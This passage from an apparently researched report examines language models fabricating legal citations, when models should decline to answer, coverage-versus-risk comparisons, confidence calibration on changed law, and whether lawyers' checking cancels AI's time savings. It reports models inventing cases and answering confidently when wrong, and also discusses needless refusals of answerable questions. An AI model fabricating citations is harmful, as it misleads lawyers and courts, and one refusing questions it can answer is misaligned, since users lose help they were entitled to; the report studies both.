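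Other models were worse at picking out the questions they would get wrong. Phi-3 declined a third of the questions, but its precision rose only from 57.2% to 62.6%. Llama 2 declined 83.2% and still got more than half of the questions it answered wrong. All these models date from 2023 or 2024. The scoring was lenient, since it generally accepted any answer that contained the right name.

Newer models still tend to answer when they should not. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* gave every model the options "no such article" and "unsure", but GPT-OSS-120B still fabricated 24% of its responses. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models to cite cases from memory. On the tasks that depended most on finding the right case, 20 of the models named specific but wrong or poorly matching cases more than 94% of the time.

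Training can encourage caution, but it should also discourage needless refusals. Franzone and colleagues include training pairs that favour refusing when the needed passage is missing, and others that penalize refusing when it is present. In one example, the question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused, and the supplied passage allows the court to do so. The preferred answer is that the passage does not require it. The rejected answer is a refusal, because the passage is sufficient to answer the question.

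### Comparing cautious systems with bold ones

A hallucination rate calculated only over answered questions can make a system that often declines to answer look better than it is. A system that answered only the five easiest of 100 questions could have a rate of 0% and be of little use. Dividing by all questions does not solve the problem, because a system that refused every question would also score 0%.

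*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a study of abstention in general, separates coverage, the share of questions answered, from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, and compares systems at the same coverage. Suppose SaulLM answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 11 wrong, a risk of 18%, while a rival answers 90 and gets 20 wrong, a risk of 22%. Comparing them at the same coverage means withholding the rival's 30 least confident answers. If 14 of its 20 errors are among those, the remaining 60 answers contain 6 errors, a risk of 10%, which is lower than SaulLM's.

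Demir provides a real example. The table shows four models on the test in which some items had no correct holding.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 21.8% | 58.1% | 43.6% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% |

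The small untrained Qwen model has the best result of the four in the first column, but it declined most of the items it could have answered. Claude Haiku 5.5 hardly ever declined, even when it should have.

With a decision model, a firm can adjust the trade-off by choosing how high the probability of "none of these" must be before the system declines. If a wrong citation counts ten times as much as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person. Wrong citations then fall to about 2% or less.

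A confidence threshold works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. It can fail when the law changes, because the model may have learned the old rule very well. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian law and found high-confidence error rates of up to 31.7%. The models were especially unreliable on recent statutory changes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. For questions about such changes, checking the current text of the statute is a better safeguard than relying on the model's confidence.

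### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Lawyers remain responsible for what they file, whatever automatic checks they use. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that AI's efficiency gains create a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj also concludes in the paper that automated checks do not remove the work of checking, because the checking system may be unreliable or opaque too.

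Suppose a memo takes eight hours to research and write by hand, and AI produces a draft in one. If the draft cites 30 cases and each takes 14 minutes to read and compare with the draft, checking takes seven hours and the lawyer saves no time. With ten cases, checking takes 2 hours 20 minutes and the lawyer still saves more than half the time. Whether the paradox holds therefore depends on the task, as a reply in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) suggests, because low-stakes work needs little checking and core legal work needs a lot.

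The practitioner critique *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (Slaw, 2025) objects that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues and experts, and that editing a reasonable draft is faster than starting from nothing. It adds that people make mistakes too, and that Yuvaraj did not measure the time involved. A reader replied in the comments that invented cases create a new kind of work, since a lawyer can spend a long time searching for a decision that does not exist.

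The reader's point is strongest for tools without a citation lookup, because a lookup can settle many such searches in seconds. Reading real cases to see whether they support the draft takes longer. How much work this adds depends on what the lawyer would have done otherwise. A lawyer researching by hand reads the cases before citing them, so some of the reading done afterwards replaces reading that would have been done earlier.

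The trial in which law students worked more productively with AI counts against the strongest version of the paradox, but their productivity gain does not show how thoroughly they checked their work. According to Liu and colleagues, newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document than the GPT-3.5 models did and draw them from less familiar cases, so checking might take more work even as models improve.

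*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that lawyers usually lack the evidence they would need to check only the parts where a tool tends to fail. Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, allows less checking when earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. Without failure rates for the same task, a lawyer has to verify everything or accept a significant risk. An update to the model can also make old test results unreliable. In the earlier example based on PARCEL's error rates, a lawyer who read only the flagged claims would miss 8 of the 50 unsupported ones, which might be acceptable for a first draft but not for a court filing.

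Human review is also imperfect. Liu and colleagues' agents found errors that lawyers had left in their briefs. For Verma, three legal analysts reviewed the same ten citations from court opinions and the same ten from briefs, and all three agreed on nine from the opinions and eight from the briefs. These samples are too small to estimate how many errors reviewers miss, and none of the studies measured how often lawyers catch hallucinations in ordinary work.

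Coming across invented citations may make people more careful. In the Indian study's survey of 380 law students, those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. These are self-reports, and students who were already careful may be more likely to notice a fake.

People without legal training have fewer ways to check. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of people using AI for legal problems. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other users for their opinion. Most accounts did not mention checking, though the people who posted them may have checked without saying so. Comparing models gives little protection if they make the same mistake. Free access to court decisions would help more. Liu and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that expected people to confirm a case with "a simple search on CanLII",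 the country's free legal database. The United States has no equally complete free source, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per search.
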